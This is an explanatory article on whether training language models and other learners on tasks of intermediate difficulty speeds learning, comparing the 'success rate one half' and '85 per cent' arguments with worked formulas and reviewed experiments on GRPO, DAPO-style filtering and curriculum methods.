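# Training at the edge of competence: do tasks of intermediate difficulty make learning most efficient?

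## What the claim says and what it is measured by

Training at the edge of competence means giving a learner tasks that it can do sometimes but not reliably. The claim is that a learner improves fastest on such tasks, and that practice on tasks it always or never manages is mostly wasted. Teachers and animal trainers held versions of this view long before anyone applied it to machines. It now matters to developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) because they train these models by having them attempt mathematics and programming problems many thousands of times, and every attempt uses computing time.

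### One model and three problems

Foster and Foerster (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, gave a small language model eight attempts at each of a number of school-level word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of about 8,000. The model was right all eight times on a problem asking for the weekly profit of a man who rents a space for $20 a week and earns $8 a day. It was right half the time on a problem about a shopper who has $500, needs two-fifths more than that, gets a 15 per cent discount, and wants to know how much she is still short. It failed every time on a problem about a fruit salad of 102 pieces in which the numbers of raspberries, green grapes and red grapes depend on one another.

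If the claim is right, the model should practice next on the shopper's problem. It makes no errors on the rent problem for training to correct, and it has no correct solutions to the fruit salad problem for training to reinforce. On the shopper's problem it produces both right and wrong solutions, which a training rule can compare.

The share of attempts that succeed estimates the *success rate*, p, which is the probability that the learner in its current state solves the task. Eight attempts give a rough estimate. If the true success rate on a problem is 5 per cent, the learner will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, so a problem with no recorded successes is often one that the learner can occasionally solve.

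### Difficulty in the task and difficulty for the learner

The worked solutions to these problems have two steps for the rent, five for the shopper and seven for the fruit salad. The number of steps depends only on the task, while the success rate also depends on the learner and changes as the learner does.

Tong, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, study tasks that consist of a sequence of actions, such as a dog learning to roll, fetch and sit. They define a task's difficulty as the negative logarithm of the learner's current probability of success, so the same task becomes less difficult as the learner improves. If a learner must get five actions right in a row and has an even chance at each, it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If its chance at each action rises to 90 per cent, it succeeds about 59 per cent of the time.

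So the edge of competence moves during training, and a label such as "medium" goes out of date. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, a later version of the same work, repeatedly picked the problems whose outcomes were most mixed for the model at that moment. On MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, the solutions to the chosen problems started short and grew longer, although the selection rule did not take length into account. On GSM8K, the model came close to 95 per cent accuracy on its training problems, and the procedure could no longer find enough mixed ones until the researchers doubled the pool it searched. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe, reports a similar drift, with the number of problems that the model solved at every attempt rising throughout training.

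A designer also cannot always tell from a task how difficult it will be. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles generated by programs with adjustable settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains and how large they are. They point out that these settings interact, and that turning one up does not necessarily make the puzzle steadily harder for a given model.

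### Selection, order and allocation

A *curriculum* is any rule that decides which tasks a learner trains on and when. It can involve three choices that writers often conflate. Selection is the choice of which tasks to include in training. For example, the DAPO recipe drops every problem that the model has just solved in all its attempts or in none. Order is the sequence of tasks, and an easy-to-hard schedule may eventually use every task in the collection. Allocation is how many attempts each task gets. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) keeps the hard problems that DAPO would discard and gives them more attempts.

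A selection rule would probably drop a problem with a success rate of 2 per cent, and an easy-to-hard schedule would postpone it. An allocation rule might raise the number of attempts from eight to 64, which lifts the chance of at least one success from 15 to 73 per cent. An experiment that favours one of these treatments is weak evidence about the other two. The treatments can also work together, and *Reinforce-Ada* proposes combining its scheme with DAPO's.

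### How a model learns from its attempts

Nearly all the methods in this debate use *gradient descent*. A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradient descent changes each of them slightly in the direction that lowers some measure of error. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which equals 1, and the error is (w − 3)². The slope of the error at that point is −4, so a step size of 0.1 raises w by 0.4, to 1.4, and the error falls from 4 to 2.56. Changing all the parameters once in this way is called an *update*.

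*Supervised fine-tuning* applies this to supplied solutions. A pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text in general, trains further to reproduce each solution one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. When training raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.69.

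Reinforcement learning instead uses the model's own attempts, and each complete attempt is called a *rollout*. For mathematics, an automatic check can compare the final answer with the known one and return a *verifiable reward* of 1 or 0. The answer 67 red grapes earns 1, and any other answer earns 0. A *policy gradient* method then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline. If one of four attempts is right and the baseline is their average reward of 0.25, the right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

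The versions of this method differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. PPO, an older and very common one, trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, to do without it. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same problem (64 of them in that work) and compares them with one another:

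advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The shopper's problem has four successes in eight rollouts, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. With a single success in eight, the success gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With eight successes or eight failures, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The rent problem and the fruit salad are therefore *zero-signal tasks*, meaning the model learns nothing from its eight rollouts on either. The spread of rewards within the group drives the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

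The point applies beyond GRPO. Foster and Foerster show that if a model always solves a problem, every partial solution it writes has an expected reward of 1. No token can raise that expectation, so the advantage is always zero. The same argument applies to a problem the model never solves. With PPO, the second network's prediction errors can still cause small updates to the model, but these are hardly useful.

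Faro and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation, and Foster and colleagues mention several groups who got much better results with no divisor. The choice matters for the argument because the divisor partly determines how much a problem's success rate affects the size of the update.

Supervised fine-tuning does not have the zero-signal problem. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's gradient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO it depends on how the rollout scored against its group. A model that fails the fruit salad problem in all eight attempts can still learn from a printed solution. So the simplest argument for training at the edge of competence applies to learning from one's own attempts, and it does not carry over to learning from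 examples without further argument.

### What counts as efficient

*Training efficiency* is improvement per unit of resource used. Researchers measure resource use in at least four ways, by counting examples (the distinct problems used), updates, attempts or computing time. The number of examples matters when people have to write the problems by hand. A method can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another, as the figures from Foster and colleagues show.

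When they added their selection rule to PPO on the MATH problems, the model reached ordinary PPO's best test accuracy in 2.5 times fewer updates. But the rule tries out four times as many problems as it keeps, so each update needed about four times the rollouts, and reaching the same accuracy took roughly 1.6 times as many rollouts in total. An update took only 280 seconds with selection, compared with 220 without, because generating rollouts was fast on their equipment and adjusting the parameters was slow. At those speeds, reaching the same accuracy took about half as long. The method was therefore more efficient when measured by updates or computing time, but less efficient when measured by rollouts. On a system where generating rollouts takes up most of the time, it could also be slower.

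A speed-up counted in updates can overstate the saving in computation, because filtering requires extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that reports on DAPO-style filtering usually count updates as "steps", when there can be five times as many rounds of sampling. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), an account of training a mathematics tutor model, puts the extra generation at three to nine times per batch. *DAPO* reports that filtering reached the same performance sooner, and argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because many systems have to wait for the few longest rollouts anyway. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the filter added over 25 per cent to the computing time per update, and that accuracy stopped improving earlier than without it.

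Faro and colleagues made the stricter comparison in one experiment, on puzzles about the probabilities of dice rolls. They gave DAPO-style filtering the same total number of rollouts as the other methods, 256,000, rather than the same number of updates. Filtering finished at 25.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.9 per cent for drawing puzzles uniformly from a fixed set of difficulty settings. The filtered runs varied by about six points, so the gap is suggestive at best, but it gives no sign that filtering greatly reduces the number of rollouts needed.

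The number of attempts needed to get a mixed group also depends on the success rate. If a trainer keeps sampling one problem with success rate p until it has at least one success and one failure, the expected number of attempts is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. This is three attempts at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 20 at 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

Researchers usually measure improvement by accuracy on unseen problems, with a single attempt at each. *Pass@k* generalises this to the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for independent attempts with success rate p. A problem with a success rate of 10 per cent has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@8 of 0.57. If training raises that rate to 50 per cent, pass@1 rises by 40 percentage points, but pass@64 hardly changes because it was already above 0.99. The model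 has become more reliable on a problem it could already solve with enough attempts. Whether edge-of-competence training does more than this is a separate dispute, which pass@1 alone cannot settle.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers usually trace the idea to the "zone of proximal development" of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017 in this translation), Vygotsky imagines two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as seven and a half. The zone is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with an adult's help, and Vygotsky holds that good teaching runs ahead of development. The zone resembles a success rate less closely than people tend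 to assume, because it depends on assisted performance, and a problem that a child never solves alone can lie well inside it.

Animal training is a closer parallel. In *shaping*, a trainer rewards successively closer approximations to the desired behaviour. The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner fed a pigeon first for turning slightly towards a spot in its cage, then only for moving nearer to it, and finally only for touching it with its beak. (The term dates from Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", according to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a study of the method.) An untrained pigeon that had to touch the spot to earn food might never be fed, and the language model has the same problem with the fruit salad.

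Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, connect shaping with the levels of video games and with "curriculum learning", the machine-learning practice of raising difficulty during training. They add that although these methods had long worked in practice, it was unclear why a particular difficulty should help, or which one. Foster and Foerster took their selection rule from work on simulated robots and applied it to language models.

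Six answers to the question of what a learner should practise next now compete:

- Practise tasks that you solve about half the time, because success-or-failure outcomes vary most there and give a training rule the most to compare.
- Practise at about 85 per cent accuracy, the figure that Wilson and colleagues derive for learners that sort things into two classes by gradient descent.
- Ignore the level of success and go where performance is changing fastest.
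- Start with easy tasks and move to hard ones, since skill at the easy ones is what makes the hard ones solvable.
- Go for the hardest tasks that you can still occasionally solve, where a rare success has the most to teach.
- Don't select by difficulty at all, because a plain random draw does about as well once the cost of choosing is on the bill.

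## The case for tasks solved about half the time

An observer learns more from a result that could have gone either way than from one that was never in doubt. Researchers in two older fields, the selection of training examples and the design of exams, expressed this in formulas, and both found that a result with two possible outcomes is most informative when each has a probability of one half.

### Older roots

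In *active learning*, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples a person will label. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules for telling spam from ordinary mail, all equally likely, and one of them is right. If 500 of the rules classify a certain message as spam and 500 do not, either label eliminates half of them, and ten messages that each split the remaining rules evenly are enough to find the right one. If nine-tenths of the remaining rules agree about each message, most labels eliminate only a tenth. Each label then provides 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an even split, and the learner needs at least 21 labels on average. A learner can rarely list every remaining rule, so a method called query by committee trains several models on the labels collected so far and requests labels for the examples that divide the models most evenly.

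The half in this argument is a share of hypotheses, which corresponds only loosely to a success rate of one half. When the surviving rules split evenly on a message, the learner can only guess, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A model that solves an open-ended mathematics problem half the time, by contrast, already knows a good deal about it.

*Item response theory*, the statistics behind many standardised exams, comes closer. In its simplest version, an examinee of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

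p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

and the information that one answer gives about θ is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a question that the examinee gets right half the time and 0.0475 for one at 95 per cent, so an examiner needs about five times as many of the easy questions to pin down the examinee's ability equally well. Guessing shifts the peak. On a four-option multiple-choice question, where a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, the most informative question is one that the examinee gets right about 68 per cent of the time.

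But the examiner gains this information, not the examinee. An examinee who gets no feedback may not improve by taking the test, so the case for *practising* on tasks solved half the time needs a separate argument. The expression p(1 − p) also appears in that argument, for a different reason.

### The slope of a success rate

Take a learner with a single task and a single parameter w, and let its success rate follow the same S-shaped logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−w). The slope of that curve is

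dp/dw = p(1 − p)

At w = 0, the success rate is 50 per cent and the slope is 0.25. The slope falls to 0.045 at both w = −3, where the success rate is about 5 per cent, and w = 3, where it is about 95 per cent. The slope approaches zero as w moves further from 0 in either direction.

Gradient ascent changes w by the slope times a step size, and the success rate p then changes by roughly the slope times the change in w. The gain in p is therefore roughly proportional to the square of p(1 − p). With a step size of 1, one update adds about 6 percentage points at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 0.2 points at 5 per cent, a ratio of 28 to 1. This is about the strongest form of the argument for one half.

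Small changes in the training rule weaken the case for tasks solved half the time. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are 0 or 1. In this one-parameter model, the average move in w is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p). The move at 50 per cent is 2.3 times the move at 5 per cent, compared with 5.3 times without the division. The average move is still largest at 50 per cent, but it falls less at other success rates.

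A real model's success rate may not follow a logistic curve, and *CurES* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that it does. Instead, it limits how far one update may shift the model's distribution over answers, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the limit is δ and the current success rate on a task is p, one update can raise that rate by at most √(2δp(1 − p)). For δ = 0.01, this allows a gain of about 7 percentage points at a success rate of 50 per cent, 3 points at 5 per cent and 1.4 points at 1 per cent. The bound relies on an approximation for small updates. Zeng and colleagues note that the method that would come close to it, the natural gradient, usually takes too much computation, so they use the formula only to decide how often to draw each problem. They also add a term so that problems with success rates away from 50 per cent are still drawn.

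### How often a group is mixed

A more familiar argument starts from zero-signal tasks, from which GRPO learns nothing. For a group of G independent rollouts, the chance of avoiding this, with at least one success and at least one failure, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | 2 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (or 99%) | 2% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% (or 95%) | 10% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
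| 20% (or 80%) | 32% | 83% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With two rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the learnability score. As the group grows, the curve flattens across the middle. With 16 rollouts, a task solved 25 per cent of the time produces a mixed group 99 times in 100, so a task at 50 per cent can do hardly any better. The chance of a mixed group is therefore a good argument against tasks at 1 per cent, but at the group sizes people commonly use, it gives almost no reason to prefer 50 per cent to 25 or 75.

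### Proofs for two simple learners

In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) set out to derive the best choice of task instead of assuming it. In their set-up, a teacher picks a task from a fixed pool, a student attempts it once and updates, and the teacher picks again. The researchers define improvement as how much closer the student's parameters get to those of an ideal student, and they assume that practising a task changes only that task's parameters.

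One of their students uses REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method. It faces tasks with a single decision between two actions, and only one of these can lead to the goal. If p* is the best success rate anyone could reach on the task and η is the step size, the expected improvement from one attempt is

2ηp(1 − p/p*)

When p* = 1, this is 2ηp(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. In general, the peak is at p*/2, half the highest attainable success rate. If luck limits even a perfect player to 60 per cent, the best time to practise is when the learner succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Because p* is usually unknown, Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, and they concede that this could mislead when the true values are all below 0.5.

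Their other student is more abstract, and its parameters are its success rates. After a success it closes a fraction a of the gap between p and p*, and after a failure it closes a smaller fraction b. The expected improvement is (ap + b(1 − p))(p* − p). This is proportional to p(p* − p), the rule they recommend, only if b is zero, meaning the student learns nothing from failing. With p* = 1, the expected improvement peaks at p = 1/2 − b/(2(a − b)). If a failure teaches a quarter as much as a success, the best success rate is one third, and if it teaches half as much, the best rate is zero. A schoolchild who reads the worked answer after getting a problem wrong may well learn from failure in this way, while a model that receives only a zero for each of its attempts is closer to b = 0.

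They then tried the rule, which they call ProCuRL, on simulated control tasks. In one of them, the learner steers an object through a gate and gets a reward only for reaching the goal. After a million training steps, a learner trained on tasks chosen by p(1 − p) averaged 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for random tasks, 0.50 for a preference for easy tasks and 0.01 for a preference for hard ones. But measuring success rates across the whole pool of tasks brought the total to 17.4 million simulated steps. A variant that estimates p from the network PPO already trains to predict rewards needed no extra steps and reached 0.71.

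The advantage was much smaller on a set of 24,000 puzzles in which the learner moves markers around a grid. The lower-compute variant scored 0.71 and random choice 0.64, with overlapping margins of error. The variant took 70 minutes, compared with 34 for random choice. Preferring easy tasks scored only 0.11 on these puzzles, although it had beaten random choice in the gate task. Preferring hard tasks scored 0.01 in both. The advantage of p(1 − p) over random choice depends heavily on the pool of tasks.

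### Sampling for learnability

Foster and Foerster's selection rule for language models comes from *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which studies how to choose practice levels for simulated agents automatically. The leading methods for this are meant to select levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's current one. Computing regret requires knowing the best possible score on every level, so in practice these methods approximate it.

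Rutherford and colleagues checked two common approximations in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and compared each level's score with its success rate. One approximation did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly with the success rate itself. The other correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but was so noisy that levels the agent had mastered often ranked alongside those it was still learning. Agents trained by these methods did much of their practice on levels they could already solve.

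Their replacement, *sampling for learnability*, scores levels by p(1 − p) directly. With the default settings it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and let the current agent play each of them.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train for 50 updates, taking half of each batch from the kept levels and half from new random ones.
4. Discard the kept levels and start again, since the agent has changed.

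They give three reasons for the score p(1 − p). The first is ProCuRL's theorems. The second is that p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that succeeds with probability p. The third is that p is the chance of a useful experience and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product is the expected improvement. This third reason is only a rough analogy for any real learner, because it holds only if a single success closes the whole gap, as it does for ProCuRL's abstract student with a = 1 and b = 0.

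To evaluate the method, they generated 10,000 random solvable levels and tested each trained agent on the levels it found hardest. Sampling for learnability did best on these levels in single-robot JaxNav and in Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes. With four robots navigating at once, it beat all the established methods. It also did better on XLand-Minigrid, a larger family of grid tasks, when given the same training time as its main competitor. Averaged over all levels in single-robot JaxNav, however, the methods performed about equally well, so the gain there was mainly in reliability on difficult levels.

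One comparison in the same experiment counts against the idea that a success rate of one half is special. The researchers also tested a version that scored levels by 1 − p, which favours the hardest, and gave it only levels they knew were solvable. In single-robot JaxNav, it did as well as sampling for learnability. When it could choose from all levels, it did poorly because its selection filled up with impossible ones. So at least in that environment, it was enough to avoid levels that were already mastered or impossible. The factor p in p(1 − p) may have helped mostly as an easy way to detect the impossible ones.

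Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. A task with a purely random outcome can keep a success rate of one half, and therefore the top score, forever, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

### Signal and noise in the gradient

A trainer never sees the true gradient, only an estimate from a handful of rollouts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, ask how good that estimate is at different success rates. Their measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. For a suitably smooth objective and a step size of 1, they show that

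expected improvement ≥ ½ × (length of true gradient)² × (1 − 1/SNR)

They then prove that for N rollouts of one problem, where N is at least 3, the ratio is below 4Np(1 − p) whenever p is under 1/4 or over 3/4. Their experiments use 24 rollouts, so the ratio is below 4.6 at a success rate of 5 per cent and below 0.95 at 1 per cent. When the ratio is below 1, the bracket is negative and improvement is no longer guaranteed. This affects many problems. Zhang and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model 50 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and it never solved about 26 per cent of them.

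The theorem does not establish that the best curriculum must give priority to intermediate problems. It puts an upper bound on the ratio near the two ends of the range but not in the middle half, so it cannot show that the ratio peaks there. A step in the proof gives an upper bound for the middle, N(N − 1)/2 at p = 0.5, or 276 for 24 rollouts, but a high upper bound does not show that the ratio is high. The guarantee is lost at low success rates only because the step size is fixed. With smaller steps, training would still make progress on average, but slowly.

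The preprint also carries a notice, dated 5 September 2025, that it contains an unspecified issue under investigation and that its results and conclusions may change. However, the algebra behind the ceiling is correct and short enough to check by hand.

The method of Zhang and colleagues tries each problem a few times, typically four to eight, and generates the remaining rollouts only if some of those attempts succeed and others fail. They also prove that, on average, this has the same effect as multiplying each problem's gradient by a weight that depends on its success rate. The weight is close to 1 for intermediate success rates and falls at the extremes to the share of rollouts used for screening, which is one third with 8 out of 24. Because the weight is never negative, a model that solves everything is still the best possible result. If a model cannot solve everything, though, the weights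 may change which problems it ends up good at.

### Distance from the optimum

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, make a claim that would settle the question for language models if it held in full. They consider training that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the model it started from. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point.

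The best model under this objective has a simple form. It takes the starting model's distribution over answers and multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Proposition 3.1 of Bae and colleagues gives a lower bound on the divergence between the starting model and this optimal one:

divergence ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, and they conclude that problems of intermediate difficulty offer the strongest learning signal.

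For right-or-wrong rewards there is no need for a bound, because their own derivation includes the exact value:

divergence = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

At p = 0.5 this equals ln cosh(1/(2β)), while the bound is 1/(8β²). The exact value is smaller than its supposed lower bound for every β: 0.120 against 0.125 for β = 1, and 4.3 against 12.5 for β = 0.1. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops the higher-order terms, but the proposition is stated for any positive β. The bound is therefore an approximation for large β, where training hardly changes the model.

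The peak moves as well. Setting the derivative of the exact expression to zero puts the maximum at

p = β − 1/(e^(1/β) − 1)

The problems furthest from their optimum are those the model solves with probability 0.49 when β = 10, 0.42 when β = 1 and almost exactly 0.10 when β = 0.1, a penalty weak enough to let the model change a lot. Bae and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of reward. For normally distributed rewards, the divergence is exactly the variance divided by 2β², but rewards of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, and this matters most when β is small.

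Even with a correct formula, this divergence measures how far the starting model is from the optimal one, whereas training efficiency depends on how far one update moves the model. For example, if the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and β = 0.1, the optimal model would solve it 96 per cent of the time. The divergence is 3.1, not much less than the 4.3 for a problem solved 50 per cent of the time. Yet only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success, so nearly every update on that problem is zero. The abstract describes the result as a bound on expected policy improvement, which is more than the proposition establishes.

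A problem that the starting model never solves has a divergence of zero. In this framework, the optimal model only reweights answers that the starting model can produce, so the starting model is already optimal on that problem.

Bae and colleagues also report better results from filtering in their own training runs, as do Zhang and colleagues. These results are only experimental evidence, because the theorems do not predict how large the benefit should be or where in the middle range it should peak.

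### One step and one task at a time

The derivations about improvement identify the task that would most improve the current learner in its next update. None of them models a whole course of training. Most also treat each task in isolation. ProCuRL's proofs assume that practice on one task does not affect the others, and the bounds in *SPEED-RL* and *CurES* cover only an update's effect on the problem that produced it.

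In the logistic model with a step size of 1, raising a task's success rate from 1 to 50 per cent takes about 110 average updates, and raising it from 50 to 95 per cent takes about 25. If tasks do not affect one another and the trainer stops practising each one when it reaches 95 per cent, bringing them all to that level takes the same total number of updates in any order. Choosing the tasks nearest to one half makes the average score rise sooner, but each hard task still has to go through its slow early stretch.

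Transfer could reduce the work. If practice on other tasks lifts a hard one from 1 to 20 per cent without extra updates, reaching 50 per cent then takes about 7 updates instead of 110. The best task to practise now might therefore be one at 80 per cent, or at 10, if many others depend on the same skill, which p(1 − p) does not measure. Tzannetos and colleagues list related tasks as a subject for future work. A follow-up by three of them, *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also takes into account how strongly each candidate task is correlated with learnable tasks from the set that the learner must eventually master. According to Rutherford and colleagues, it outperforms the original rule, but the trainer has to know that set in advance.

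## The case for tasks solved about 85 per cent of the time

The 85 per cent figure also comes from finding the difficulty at which a small change in the learner most affects the success rate. Wilson and colleagues study a narrower kind of task, in which the learner sorts each stimulus into one of two classes. They also assume a different kind of improvement, in which the learner's perception becomes less noisy.

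### From noise to an error rate

Their main example is a test that psychologists give to both people and monkeys. A patch of dots appears on a screen. Most move at random, but a small fraction drift together to the left or right, and the participant reports which. The larger the fraction that drifts together, the easier the trial.

Suppose the dots drift to the right. The learner condenses what it sees into a single number, called the decision variable:

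h = Δ + n

Here Δ is the strength of the evidence in the stimulus, and n is the noise that imperfect perception adds. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner answers "right" if h is above zero and "left" if it is below, so it makes a mistake whenever the noise outweighs the evidence. This happens with probability

error rate = F(−βΔ)

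where β = 1/σ is the learner's precision and F(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Learning means raising β.

The best stimulus to practise on is then the one for which a small rise in β removes the most errors. Differentiating the error rate with respect to β shows that errors fall at the rate

Δ · φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the Gaussian curve. Take a learner with β = 1. On a faint stimulus with Δ = 0.2, it is wrong 42 per cent of the time, and the formula gives only 0.08, because there is so little evidence that clearer perception hardly helps. On a strong stimulus with Δ = 3, it is wrong about once in 740 trials, and the formula gives 0.01, because almost no errors remain to remove. At Δ = 1 it gives 0.24.

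The maximum is at βΔ = 1, where the derivative with respect to Δ is zero and the evidence equals one standard deviation of the noise. The error rate is then F(−1), or 15.87 per cent, so the accuracy is 84.13 per cent, which the name of the rule rounds up to 85. Because the condition depends only on the product of β and Δ, the best accuracy stays the same throughout training. The best stimulus becomes weaker as the learner's precision improves, so a learner that has doubled its precision should practise on evidence half as strong.

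The figure depends on the shape of the noise. With Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, the best error rate is 18.4 per cent. With Cauchy noise, where extreme values are far more common, it is 25 per cent. The best accuracy is therefore about 84 per cent for Gaussian noise, 82 per cent for Laplace and 75 per cent for Cauchy, and a trainer seldom knows which kind of noise a learner has.

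### Why the answer is not one half

Guessing explains part of the gap between the two recommendations. On a two-way choice, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, which moves the peak upwards, as it does for multiple-choice exam questions. If an examinee either knows the answer to a two-option question or guesses, the success rate rises from 50 to 100 per cent as ability increases, and on a logistic curve it rises most steeply at the halfway point, 75 per cent.

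The rest comes from what learning changes. In the earlier one-parameter model, learning shifts the learner along the logistic curve, whose slope is p(1 − p). If learning instead changes β, a multiplier on the evidence Δ, the same curve gives p = 1/(1 + e^−βΔ). The slope with respect to β is Δ · p(1 − p), which is zero at 50 per cent accuracy, because Δ is zero there, and largest at about 82 per cent.

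The two figures are therefore compatible, but neither necessarily applies in the other's setting. If practice mainly reduces noise in a choice between two options, the derivation supports training at an accuracy in the low to mid 80s. It gives no reason to keep a model at 85 per cent on problems where the chance of guessing the answer is close to zero.

### How much the exact figure matters

Wilson and colleagues also work out how fast precision grows if a trainer keeps adjusting the stimuli to hold the error rate constant:

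β(t)² = β₀² + 2ηKt

Here β₀ is the starting precision, η is the step size and t is the number of trials. K equals x · φ(x), where x is the strength of the evidence in standard deviations of the noise. The number of trials needed to reach a given precision is proportional to 1/K, so we can easily compare other accuracies with the optimum.

| Accuracy during training | Trials needed, relative to the optimum |
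|---|---|
| 99% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.08 |
| 84% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.03 |
| 75% | 1.13 |
| 70% | 1.33 |
| 60% | 2.5 |

A trainer who aims for a success rate of 84 per cent and gets 78 loses very little efficiency, and any rate from 75 to 90 per cent requires at most 13 per cent more trials than the optimal rate.

This is consistent with the paper's best-known claim about speed, that training at the optimal accuracy is exponentially faster, because the comparison there is with training at a fixed difficulty. At a fixed difficulty, the learner sees equally strong evidence throughout, and its error rate falls as it improves. With Gaussian noise, its precision then grows no faster than roughly the square root of the logarithm of time, whereas it grows as the square root of time when the trainer holds the error rate constant.

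Keeping stimuli fixed slows learning only slightly at first, but the delay grows quickly. If two learners start at the optimal accuracy and only one gets fainter stimuli as it improves, the other takes 1.4 times as long to double its precision, 5 times as long to triple it and 65 times as long to quadruple it. By then, the learner with fixed stimuli makes about three errors in 100,000 trials and has almost nothing left to learn from. The slowdown is milder with Cauchy noise, because precision on fixed stimuli still grows as the cube root of time.

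Any constant error rate strictly between 0 and 50 per cent gives square-root growth, so most of the exponential gain comes from raising the difficulty as the learner improves. Choosing 84 per cent accuracy over 75 or 90 adds little.

### Three simulated learners

The theory assumes that learning follows the slope of the error rate exactly and changes only the amount of noise. Wilson and colleagues tested it in three simulations that fit these assumptions less closely.

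The simplest simulation used a perceptron, a one-layer network from the early days of machine learning that changes its weights only after a mistake. The researchers trained it at error rates from 1 to 50 per cent, in steps of one point, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 trials at each. It learned fastest near the predicted 16 per cent, even though higher error rates gave it more corrections. At very high error rates, the stimuli lie so close to the boundary between the classes that each correction carries little information about where the boundary is.

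They then trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was odd or even, or whether it was below 5. A second network, which had already mastered the task, rated the difficulty of each image, and they used these ratings to hold the first network's error rate at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent for 5,000 trials. Over 1,000 runs of each task, accuracy on the test images peaked at or near a training error rate of 15 per cent, and the best and worst settings differed by around 10 per cent. This is good evidence for a peak in the middle of that range, but steps of five points are too coarse to show whether the best training accuracy is 84 per cent or, say, 82.

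The last simulation used Law and Gold's model of how monkeys learn the moving-dots task. The model has 7,200 simulated neurons that respond to motion, and it learns from the difference between expected and actual reward. It also contains noise that practice cannot remove, which in theory leaves the best accuracy for training unchanged. The simulated results followed the predicted curve closely. The predicted differences in behaviour between training at error rates of 6, 17 and 38 per cent were small, though Wilson and colleagues thought an experiment could detect them.

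None of these results came from living learners. *Learning is Optimized When We Fail 15% of the Time* (Blue, 2019), a university press release, reports Wilson as saying that the rule also held in previous studies of animal learning. But the paper contains no animal data, only the simulation of Law and Gold's model, and it describes testing how training accuracy affects learning as an important direction for future work. Wilson expected the rule to apply mostly to perceptual learning, such as a radiologist learning to spot tumours, and would not conclude that students should aim for a B average.

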